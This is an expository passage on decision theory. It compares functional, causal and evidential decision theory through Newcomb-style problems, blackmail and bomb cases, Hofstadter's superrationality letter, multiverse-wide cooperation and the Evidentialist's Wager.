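Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 will both show 7,336, even if they are at opposite ends of the universe and were built by civilisations that never had contact. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function, meaning that both would have behaved differently if the function had given a different answer.

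Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Someone who copies down a calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

The Being in Newcomb's problem needs only an accurate model of how the agent decides, such as a simulation or a set of notes, and need not be a copy of the agent. The model and the agent then produce the same answer for the same reason, as the calculators do. Errors in the model weaken the dependence but do not remove it.

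### Which node to set

Both CDT and FDT can use causal graphs and interventions. In the notation of this report's earlier formulas, with S for a possible state of the world, the two rules are

- CDT: U(A) = Σ over S of P(S|do(act = A)) · u(A, S)
- FDT: U(A) = Σ over S of P(S|do(output = A)) · u(A, S)

Here "output" is what the agent's decision procedure returns when it receives the agent's credences, its graph of the world and its observations. The graphs for Newcomb's problem show why this matters. The node that the agent sets is in bold:

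- CDT: prediction ← brain state → **act**
- FDT: prediction ← **output** → act

Setting the output of the decision procedure changes both the act and the prediction, whereas setting only the act leaves the prediction unchanged. The arrow from output to prediction represents a logical connection, so it does not require backward causation.

### Four cases

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
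| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy | Decline the $1,000 | Take it | Decline it |
| Smoking gene | Do not smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Hitchhiker, after the rescue | Do not pay | Do not pay | Pay |

In Newcomb's problem with a Being that is right 99% of the time, box 2 is full with probability 0.99 if the output is "one box" and 0.01 if it is "both". The expected values are therefore $990,000 for "one box" and $11,000 for "both", the same as under EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, cite this agreement when they argue that Newcomb's problem does not show what is wrong with EDT.

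FDT and EDT can disagree when the prediction isn't based on the agent's decision procedure. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor that looks only at eye colour, in a population where 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both boxes, since the prediction doesn't depend on her procedure. EDT agrees if she knows her eye colour, because her choice is then no further evidence about the prediction. But if she doesn't know it, and people with other eye colours mostly take one box, her choice is evidence about her eye colour and so about the money. EDT can then recommend taking one box, while FDT still recommends taking both.

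In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, played against an exact copy, FDT values declining the $1,000 at $1,000,000 and taking it at $1,000. When an agent is unsure which graph is right, Levinstein and Soares average over the possible graphs using its present credences. Let q be a prisoner's credence that the other runs the same procedure, and r her credence that the other declines if not. Then

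- U(decline) = [q + (1 − q)r] × 1,000,000
- U(take) = (1 − q)r × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Declining is better whenever q is above 0.001. A similarity that comes from some other source, such as two prisoners having grown up in the same generous town, can matter under EDT but makes no difference under FDT.

Fred's gene neither runs his decision procedure nor predicts its output. Setting the output therefore doesn't change his credence that he has the gene, so he should smoke according to both FDT and CDT.

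Drawing the graph takes some care because a gene cannot change what a fixed function returns for fixed inputs, so it must affect smoking in another way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the gene gives people a desire to smoke, and the agent can't tell which desires it has. They call the problem "badly confused" and suggest that philosophers stop using it, partly because the correlation would vanish in a population of EDT followers.

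They prefer a case in which self-knowledge is no help to EDT. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter;
- she has termites and will not pay on receiving it.

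Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that the house is sound. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays. But her procedure affects only whether she gets a letter. If the chance of termites is 10%, a procedure of paying costs her $100,900 on average (0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000), and a procedure of refusing costs $100,000. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing. A version of EDT that chose a policy before any letter came would also recommend refusing, which suggests that the problem comes partly from when EDT evaluates the choice, not only from its use of correlations.

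### Paying after the rescue

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which FDT recommends a different choice from both older theories. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if the driver predicts that she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but predicts correctly 99% of the time. Being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

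Suppose that she has reached the city. She knows that the driver predicted she would pay, and she is safe whatever she does now. CDT recommends keeping the money because paying brings her nothing. EDT agrees, since paying is no longer evidence about whether she will be rescued. FDT recommends paying. It compares what would happen, on average, with each output of her procedure for the input "I have reached the city":

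- U(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990
- U(do not pay) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

The difference comes from how FDT treats observations. EDT and CDT agents update their credences on what they see and then compare acts. In FDT, an observation is an input to the procedure and determines which output the agent sets. The driver predicted the procedure's output for the input the traveller now has, so when she imagines not paying, she also imagines that the driver probably left her in the desert.

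An agent that chooses this way still uses what it learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objected to judging choices by earlier credences. He argued that someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. A commenter on the post replied that even by her earlier credences, the policy "take whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always take avocado". Acting on new information is usually the best policy, except when somebody else has already responded to a prediction of what the agent would do with that information.

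Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure as the hitchhiker case. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the agent can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and they suspect that the framing explains the difference. Followers of EDT would pay to avoid looking inside box 2, and one advantage of FDT's advice is that its followers don't need to.

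### An option that is worse in every column

Levinstein and Soares also want cases in which people's intuitions about CDT are less divided than they are about Newcomb's problem. They change the story of the man in Damascus, for whom any decision to go to one city makes the other look safer. Death is now a perfect predictor, and the man has a third option, which is to climb Mount Olympus. Dying there would let him talk to the gods. The payoffs, including the cost of the climb, are

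| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative in every column, so CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever the man goes, so the only possible outcomes are 500 if he climbs and 0 if he doesn't. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend climbing.

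In another variation, taken from Ahmed, the man may go to either city for free or pay $1 to let a truly random coin decide. Death cannot predict the coin, so paying gives him a 50% chance of a life he values at $1,000, for a net value of $499. CDT treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice, so it always values at least one city at $500 or more, and he refuses the coin. Schwarz says most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong here. The case is still awkward for them, because the man is certain to die without the coin. It is less useful as an argument for FDT in particular, since EDT also recommends buying the coin.

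### The blackmailer and the bomb

Schwarz thinks FDT's own advice is much worse. Suppose someone could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay and seldom threatens anyone else. FDT recommends refusing, because people whose procedure refuses are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this "insane", because the victim is already being blackmailed and no choice they make now can change that.

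Whether FDT recommends refusing blackmail depends on how often the blackmailer threatens people who will refuse. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the demand is $1,000 and the secret would cost the victim $1,000,000 if revealed. If the blackmailer threatens 0.09% of the people who will refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so FDT recommends paying.

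MacAskill's own example vividly shows how badly following FDT can turn out for an agent. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box. She made a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to this choice.

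FDT recommends the left box. Returning "left" leads to a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴, while returning "right" almost always costs $100, so going right is better only if burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any acceptable decision theory must respect it.

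The commenter who answered the sandwich example replies that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it. If a trillion trillion people were disposed to go left, about one would find a bomb, and the rest would save $100. Another commenter notes that the problem doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, its choice was a response to a different input, and updateless decision theory also recommends going right.

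The first reply shows why someone might want this disposition before the prediction. It gives the unlucky person facing the bomb no reason to go left, unless that person already accepts that acts should be judged from the earlier standpoint. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to keep the advice without claiming that going left is rational. It describes FDT as a general promise to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to in advance, so the person facing the bomb is being loyal to an earlier self. This makes the act easier to understand, but someone who never made the promise would seem to have no promise to keep, and FDT gives that person the same advice.

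MacAskill would evaluate dispositions separately from acts, as some two-boxers do. Under CDT, it can then be rational to become a person who refuses blackmail, even if a particular refusal is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory of rational choice should not give people a reason to stop following it.

### Better by what measure?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that agents who follow it get more of what they want. They limit this claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do, and not on the theory it follows. They admit they cannot define fairness precisely. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

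He also describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A follower of CDT in his position would not have children and would be happy.

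A commenter objected that if every generation reasons exactly alike, the story needs an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that he meant the father had only probably made the same choice. The example is then coherent, but it does not show which theory does better overall. A man who compares possible lives before he knows whether he will be born may prefer the procedure that has children, but he no longer has that reason once he exists.

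### If a mathematical fact were otherwise

A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's procedure returns "one box", then supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They and Levinstein just draw the graph that seems right for each case in their papers.

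Schwarz explains why this may be a serious gap. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. So if FDT returned "both", box 2 would be empty, but it would also be full and contain a round square. An agent could avoid this by refusing to draw some of the consequences, but its credences might then violate the laws of probability. It is also unclear how much else to change, including whether a procedure that had returned something different in this problem would have done so in other problems too.

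In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents can avoid supposing something impossible. They do not know exactly which function they run, so they can suppose that "my procedure, whichever it is" recommends taking two boxes, which could have been true because they could have had a different procedure. Only an agent certain of its own procedure, such as a program that can read its source code, has to suppose something impossible. Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, thinks even this is manageable if one treats the supposition as a change in what the agent's mathematical symbols mean. He leaves open which changes of meaning are reasonable.

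His solution works well for a predictor that examined the agent, because a different procedure would have led to a different prediction. It is harder to apply to a distant copy, because if the agent had run a different procedure, the copy would presumably still have run the old one and the two would no longer have matched. To make both change together, one must suppose that the shared function itself gives a different answer, or add a rule that changes every copy at once. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal because it needs such a rule for predictors.

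### When two systems run the same procedure

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which procedure a system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. The two calculators are doing the same calculation if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different ones if it means "negative", though the foreign machine is physically the same in either case.

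This is less worrying for two runs of one program on identical machines, because any way of reading the first machine's output can be applied to the second's. The difficulty grows as the procedures become less alike. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing a person's procedure would also change their brother's, or whether changing the procedure of one version of a language model would change the next version's. Levinstein and Soares accept that they need a theory of similarity between procedures and do not have one.

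Statistical correlation alone cannot establish that two procedures are linked in the sense FDT requires. If two procedures counted as linked whenever one's output was evidence about the other's, FDT would count correlations it is supposed to ignore. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of a program that checks whether people have a lesion and, if they do, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking would be evidence about the program's output, but giving up smoking would not protect anyone.

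MacAskill adds that FDT's advice can change abruptly. Suppose that a brain lesion makes people take one box and also, through some mechanical process, fills box 2. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person sees the lesion, predicts one-boxing and fills the box. FDT presumably recommends taking only one box, although the frequencies are the same. One can imagine a series of increasingly sophisticated mechanisms between these two cases, and it is hard to believe that a tiny change in one of them should reverse the advice.

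Many realistic predictors don't model the agent's decision procedure, as FDT's case for one-boxing requires. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both. MacAskill reports Abram Demski's suggestion that FDT could accept two-boxing against such predictors. That would be consistent, but it would give up part of the theory's appeal, since many people favoured one-boxing because one-boxers get rich, however the predictor works.

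### Copies and entangled particles

Neither of the main papers on FDT discusses entangled particles, so what the theory implies about them is an inference from its definitions.

A distant copy is the simplest case for FDT. The copy's choice depends on the same function as the agent's, so the agent should take the correlation into account at any distance, even if the two have no shared past. Letting a coin choose for the agent would break the correlation, but this doesn't count against FDT, because the coin would replace the procedure they share.

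An entangled particle does not run the agent's procedure. When an agent chooses a detector setting, the output of its procedure determines the setting, but what the setting then affects depends on physics. FDT therefore needs an outside account of physical dependence, as CDT does. MacAskill's description supports this reading. He says that FDT behaves like CDT except for correlations that come from the agent's algorithm.

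The agent's explanation of the correlation makes no difference to bets on the distant reading alone, because no-signalling gives every setting the same value. It does matter in Ahmed and Caulton's bets on whether two lamps match. A player who thinks that one detector influences the other uses the observed frequencies and bets "different". A player who thinks that the remote past fixed both her choice and the particles' instructions should treat the instructions like Fred's gene and hold her credences about them fixed. FDT then gives the same advice as CDT, which can be to bet "same".

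FDT could differ from CDT if the source of the particles were a predictor. If the source in Cavalcanti's game numbers the marbles by modelling Alice's decision procedure, the numbers depend on that procedure's output, and FDT recommends playing for the million. FDT gives her no reason to count the correlation if she and the source only share a common cause. The marbles could show the same frequencies in both cases, so MacAskill's objection about abrupt changes applies here too.

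Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an agent should hold the laws of nature ("nomic" constraints) fixed when imagining a different output. If the quantum correlations are laws with no cause behind them, a follower of FDT could then use the observed frequencies and bet "different", as Koberinski and colleagues want causal decision theorists to do. But if the laws are deterministic, holding them all fixed while changing the agent's choice may require a different past, and perhaps a different gene for Fred. A defender of FDT who wants Fred to smoke must then explain why the quantum correlation should be held fixed when the correlation between smoking and the gene should not.

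## Correlated agents beyond any causal contact (1983 to 2021)

EDT and FDT give the same advice about a distant copy that runs the agent's own program. But most reasoners elsewhere in the universe would not be copies of anyone on Earth. At best, they would think about some problems in a similar way, and nobody here could ever check how similar. It is therefore unclear how much one agent's choice can reveal about theirs.

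### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, wrote to twenty friends inviting them to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for real money. Hofstadter (1985) reprints the letter in *Sanity and Survival*. Each friend had to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anybody, and the answer counted as a move against each of the other 19. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector earned $5 from a cooperator, who got nothing. Each player would receive $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

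Hofstadter hoped all twenty players would choose C. He argued that if reasoning alone settles the answer, it must settle it the same way for everybody. Two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, although neither influences the other. A pupil who first writes 49 and then corrects it should also change her mind about what the other pupils have written in their sealed envelopes, although her correction doesn't change their answers. So a player needs to compare only $57 with $19. Hofstadter called a group of reasoners *superrational* if they are rational, depend on one another to be rational, depend on one another to depend on this, and so on.

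Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so defectors received $43 each and cooperators $15. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the choice, but defected because nothing he did would affect the others. Hofstadter thought that even the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong reasons. The philosopher Dan Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Another friend didn't want to go on record as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

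Hofstadter's argument is about players who rely on reasoning alone, so the result does not refute it, but it does show how much similarity among players the argument requires. Suppose that k of the other players would choose as a given player does, and that the rest would defect regardless. Cooperating earns her $3 from each of those k players, while defecting earns her $1 from each of the 19 others, so cooperating is better only if k is at least seven.

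One friend, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical, predicted six or seven cooperators, and then defected, because defecting pays more against any fixed number. Hofstadter thought that Buresh should have assumed that his final choice was typical too. Buresh could have answered, as in the tickle defence, that he had already learned what he could about the others from his wavering. Who is right depends on whether his final choice gave him further evidence about the others once he had noticed the wavering.

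Similarity can also make cooperation collapse. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised, each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who refrained get nothing. A player does better on average by pushing if each of the other 19 independently has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. A player who hesitates slightly has reason to think the others are hesitating too, which gives everyone more reason to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought quick thinkers would be especially prone to it.

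### The same words on two whiteboards

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021) describes a case in which the two agents are exactly alike. They are copies of a deterministic AI system, running in identical simulated rooms far apart and receiving exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Each room has a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes on its board, the other writes too. The copies could not make their boards differ even if they were offered $10,000,000 to do so.

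Carlsmith finds it "totally crazy" to take the $1,000, because the two copies cannot choose differently. He says each has a kind of "acausal control" over a board that may be light-years away. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a reply to the essay, argues that a faulty framing makes this seem magical. Followers of EDT and FDT can accept the advice to leave the $1,000 without using the word "control", since EDT needs only the evidence and FDT needs only the shared program.

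The copies cannot use their whiteboards to send each other messages. Suppose a coin lands heads in one room and the copy there wants to report it. If the coin in the other room also landed heads, the other copy learns nothing new from the report. If it landed tails, the copies have received different inputs, and what they write may no longer match, because the correlation covers only what they have in common. Entangled particles cannot be used to send messages either, but the choice of setting for one particle is no evidence about the distant reading, whereas one copy's choice is conclusive evidence about the other's.

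Distance therefore prevents either copy from influencing the other or checking what the other did, but both still run the same program. Carlsmith expects their choices to match even if they differ slightly, as when one has a blue hat and the other a red one. But his intuition depends on how similar they are. In a practice round with play money, exact copies would still make the same choices, however oddly they behaved. Near copies who were just playing around might soon choose differently, even if they would make the same choice when the money was real.

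### Trading without contact

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies Hofstadter's idea to civilisations that can never meet. The argument has five premises:

- The universe, or a multiverse, is large enough to contain a great many agents who are out of reach. An infinite ordinary space would do.
- Some of these agents reason about problems like this one much as the agent does, but have different values.
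- They care about what happens in places they will never see.
- Agents can sometimes do a lot for other values at little cost to their own.
- A correlation between decisions can be a reason to act without any causal link.

A follower of CDT rejects the last premise. She could influence a copy or a prediction by committing herself before somebody copied her or predicted her choice, but she cannot influence the distant agents this way, because they did not get their way of thinking from her.

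For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering may live where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or help create a flourishing society, which is worth 100 to distant agents who also value art and knowledge. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art may live in a world full of interesting things and neglected suffering. If the two reason alike, her decision to help create the flourishing society is evidence that the other agent will relieve suffering, giving up little art to do so.

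According to Oesterheld, the correlation comes from similar decision procedures, whereas in medical cases a gene causes the choice. This similarity limits what an agent can hope to gain. If Dennis adopts the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis" because it benefits him, then Dana, who reasons in the same way, will exempt herself instead.

An agent can receive help from agents other than the ones she helps. In one of Oesterheld's examples, players stand in a long line, and each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. A player who does not know her position should give, because the person before her probably reasons as she does. *Invitation to comment on a draft* points out that nobody has to verify that the help arrived. It is enough to know beforehand that others reason similarly.

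The paper estimates the gains with a simple model. Suppose that n agents all make the same choice and have unrelated values. Each can gain b for its own values or give g to each of k agents chosen at random. If all of them help, the chance that a particular agent benefits from any one act is k/n, so its expected gain is

n × (k/n) × g = kg

Helping is better if kg is greater than b. When each act helps one agent, the help only has to be worth slightly more to the stranger than the same effort would be worth to the helper.

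Real correlations would be far from perfect. Oesterheld replies that a large number of agents makes up for this. If one agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, that agent can expect ten million more cooperators. But in the simple model, a larger population also means more agents who could receive each favour. If the others become only 1% more likely to help, the expected gain is about 0.01kg, regardless of n.

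A large number of agents does strengthen the case for helping if many of them share each set of values, because a favour to those values then counts for all who hold them. Suppose the billion agents are divided equally among 1,000 sets of values, and each act of help serves one other set. An agent's decision to help is then evidence of about 10,000 extra favours to its own values. It is also evidence that about 10,000 agents who share those values will each give up b to help others, as the agent itself does. Helping is better if 10,000g is greater than 10,001b, so even a weak correlation is enough when g exceeds b by more than 0.01%.

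An agent cannot ask distant strangers what they value, so Oesterheld suggests looking for clues in biological and cultural evolution. Oesterheld also proposes that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utilities. Choosing the weights is difficult because there is no agreed scale for comparing different agents' utilities. Equal weights might require a millionaire to spend half her resources on a beggar's wishes and get little in return, which would give her no reason to join. Oesterheld therefore prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, but leaves open how to measure it.

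The paper advises agents to give up resources that are mildly useful to them but very valuable to others, and to stop campaigning on issues where cooperators are evenly split. It also recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that future AI systems reason well about decision theory.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

Oesterheld's argument is for people who already reject CDT. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2021) argues that people who think CDT is probably right should also take distant agents into account in their choices.

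The paper's main example is Newcomb's problem with medicine instead of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life. If the predictor is right with probability R about each choice, the evidential advantage of taking only box B is

10R − [11(1 − R) + R] = 20R − 11

Suppose R is 0.6, so one life is at stake under each theory, and the agent has credence 0.1 in EDT and 0.9 in CDT. If she weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it, she compares 0.1 with 0.9 and takes both boxes.

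Now add n exact copies of her in distant places, each facing boxes of its own. She is an altruist, so she cares about the people they might save as much as about those she might save herself. Her choice is evidence about what all the copies do, but affects none of them. The evidential stakes rise to 1 + n lives, while the causal stakes stay at one. She should take only box B if

0.1 × (1 + n) > 0.9

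which means that n must be greater than 8. With eight copies the options tie, and with nine the advice flips. If the distant agents are not copies, and her taking one box makes each of them only 1% more likely to do so, n must be greater than 800.

| Credence in EDT | Predictor's accuracy | Exact copies needed | Agents needed if each is 1% more likely to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 9 | 801 |
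| 0.1 | 99% | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 60% | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 11 | 1,026 |

MacAskill and colleagues use the figures in the bottom row, where 1,025 agents would produce a tie. They consider this number small because, by one estimate, the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. They add that the argument also works for someone unsure whether to follow CDT or FDT.

The calculation assumes that an agent should hedge between theories instead of following the one she thinks most likely. In one example the paper uses to support hedging, the closed box may hold a million doses and the open box holds only a stick of gum. Even people who favour CDT may feel that they should leave the gum. But hedging requires a rule for weighing the theories, and an agent who is unsure of that rule needs another rule to settle her doubt, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major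 challenge and leave open whether people ought to hedge.

The calculation also assumes that one can compare the stakes under the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues assign each outcome the same value under both, on the grounds that EDT and CDT differ only in which probabilities they use. This is plausible for someone who wants to save lives, since a life does not become more valuable when she changes her mind about decision theory.

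A critic can object that a common scale is biased towards EDT, because only the evidential stakes grow with the number of agents. MacAskill and colleagues compare this objection with one from ethics. If total and average utilitarianism assign the same stakes in a world with one person, the total view will dominate in any larger world. They reply that a common scale can also favour CDT. In their example, the agent has an evil twin who makes the same choice and gives half as much money to a harmful cause. The evidential stakes fall from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes remain $10,000.

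The reply shows that the scale is not biased in every case, but in a universe full of similar agents EDT will nearly always have the higher stakes. Someone who scaled the theories to have equal stakes in each decision would avoid this, and would follow CDT if her credence in it were 0.9. But she would then follow CDT even when only a stick of gum was at stake according to CDT and a million lives were at stake according to EDT.

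The wager is stronger in an infinite universe, but it requires a way to compare infinite totals. If infinitely many copies save ten people each, the total number saved is the same infinity as if they save one each. To rank the two outcomes, MacAskill and colleagues compare the expected value within larger and larger regions around the agent. The evidential stakes then grow without limit, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favor its recommendation. In the bets on entangled particles, a tiny credence could change the advice only when little was at stake, but here it overrules near-certainty in CDT, which some people will take as a reason to distrust the method. The method also conflicts with the principle that two worlds are equally good if the same people exist in both and are equally well off, because its ranking can depend on how far those people live from the agent.

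### Which agents count as similar

An agent's choice can be uninformative about other agents when she already has other evidence about them. Oesterheld imagines a game like Hofstadter's in which a postal worker, who predicts players' answers almost perfectly, tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice then gives her almost no further evidence about them, so EDT recommends defecting. Oesterheld thinks superrationality seldom matters on Earth because people here usually know a good deal about one another. An agent has very little other evidence about distant agents, so her own choice is more important as evidence about them.

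An agent's knowledge of her own reasons can also weaken the correlation. An act done only for one reason is no evidence about agents who do not care about that reason. Someone who takes one box because the wager persuaded her learns little about agents who are certain of either theory, since the wager would not have swayed them. Carlsmith raises the same problem for a person who votes because voting is evidence of a high turnout. The more she relies on unusual decision theory, the less she can learn about ordinary voters from her choice.

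It is therefore unclear which class of agents she should see herself as representing. She is a human being, an altruist, someone who hedges between theories and someone who has read a particular argument, and each description puts her in a different class. Oesterheld suspects no simple principle determines how decisions in different situations correlate, and compares the task with finding the general rule behind an act in Kant's ethics. He expects a complete theory of how to learn and decide would give an answer, but nobody has one.

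The wager depends on the number of agents multiplied by how much the choice shifts the probability for each agent. In the example with credence 0.1 and an accuracy of 60%, this product must exceed 8. A wider class contains more agents, but they are less similar to the one choosing. If 10¹⁶ people were in the same position, a shift of 10⁻¹⁵ for each would be enough. But nobody can measure a shift that small, and it might be in the opposite direction.

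Some agents might tend to do the *opposite* of what the decision-maker does. If there were enough of them, EDT would recommend taking both boxes in the medicine case, and the stakes would still be enormous. MacAskill and colleagues reply that, by ordinary induction, an agent should expect others to be similar to her unless she has a special reason to think herself unusual. In Oesterheld's example, someone who believes that 0.1% of agents cooperate should raise her estimate if she learns that one randomly chosen agent does.

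There is also a mathematical limit on how far large groups can disagree. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. For n agents who each cooperate or defect, Oesterheld shows that the average covariance between pairs, a measure of how much their choices vary together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/[4(n − 1)]. For a billion agents, the lower limit is almost zero. This rules out widespread opposition, but the average could still be zero or slightly negative, and a particular agent may not be typical.

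The induction is most convincing for agents who face the same problem and know much the same things. Carlsmith tests it on people who are much less alike. Someone reading about prison camps in the First World War might hope that the guards were kind. She and the guards are human and may make some decisions in similar ways, so her kindness today could be very weak evidence of theirs. Carlsmith wonders whether a person who tried to improve the camps by being kind today would be crazy, but says that the strength of such correlations is partly an empirical question.

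Carlsmith rejects CDT but does not know what should replace it. He strongly suspects that any attempt to cooperate across a multiverse based on present understanding would look misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it were correct. Researchers have continued to study Oesterheld's proposal under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists work on it up to 2025 but says it is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

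## Can the problem occur, and who ends up richer? (2014 to 2026)

Nobody can check whether cooperating with distant agents leads to better outcomes, because nobody can observe what those agents choose. Newcomb's original problem should be easier to test, but many philosophers doubt that anyone could ever face it.

### Bermúdez's challenge

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation could fit the whole description of the problem as people naturally understand it. Ahmed, who defends one-boxing, agrees that no real person has ever faced the problem or ever will. According to Slezak's *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), Jeffrey eventually compared Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase, in which no single step looks wrong but the whole cannot exist. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez examined the proposed real-life cases and concluded that none was a genuine Newcomb problem.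 He challenged his opponents to describe one in full and to explain how a rational person could have the conditional credences it requires.

The credences are harder to explain. A person knows a lot about her own upbringing, tastes and train of thought, and, as in the tickle defence, she may then get no further evidence from her choice about what the boxes contain. Schwarz suggests a way to avoid this in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. An experimenter tells a subject that she faced the boxes yesterday, that her choice yesterday determined what they contain today, and that he blocked her memory of it. The story need not be true. Schwarz thinks many people would, in the right circumstances, give it a credence above 0.8.

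### A predictor that sorts people into groups

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) takes up Bermúdez's challenge with a predictor that needs no future technology. It sorts people by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall or have a large brain. Groups of people differ in almost every habit anyone has measured, so they very probably differ in how often they take one box.

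In one of Neal's numerical examples there are two groups. For 1,000 people, the figures are

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 800 | 200 |
| Would take one box | 40 | 110 |
| Would take both | 760 | 90 |
| Chance that the predictor predicts "one box" | 13.9% | 100% |

A predictor that went with the majority in each group would correctly predict 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicted "one box" for a random 13.9% of group 1, it would correctly predict 77% of each. At that accuracy, V is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both, so EDT and CDT disagree.

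The predictor has to lie to learn how each group chooses, because people's answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do with real money. The predictor tells a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem in which the predictions are, say, 80% accurate, and bribes others to pose as past players. If the choices in the sample don't allow 80% accuracy, the predictor announces a lower figure to a new sample, and repeats this until the announced figure is true. Later players then have a true belief based on a real record. Neal expects that nobody will ever do this, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

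There is a little evidence that people are this predictable. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, and the stakes were around a dollar. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. But they chose the rule after seeing those 40 people's answers, so it would probably be less accurate for other people.

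### What the player may know

Neal's answer to Bermúdez would not work if the players knew both their group and the predictor's method. A member of group 2 would then know that her box was full, and under either theory she should take both boxes. Neal finds this flaw in a published story about an oracle who asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that her box is empty.

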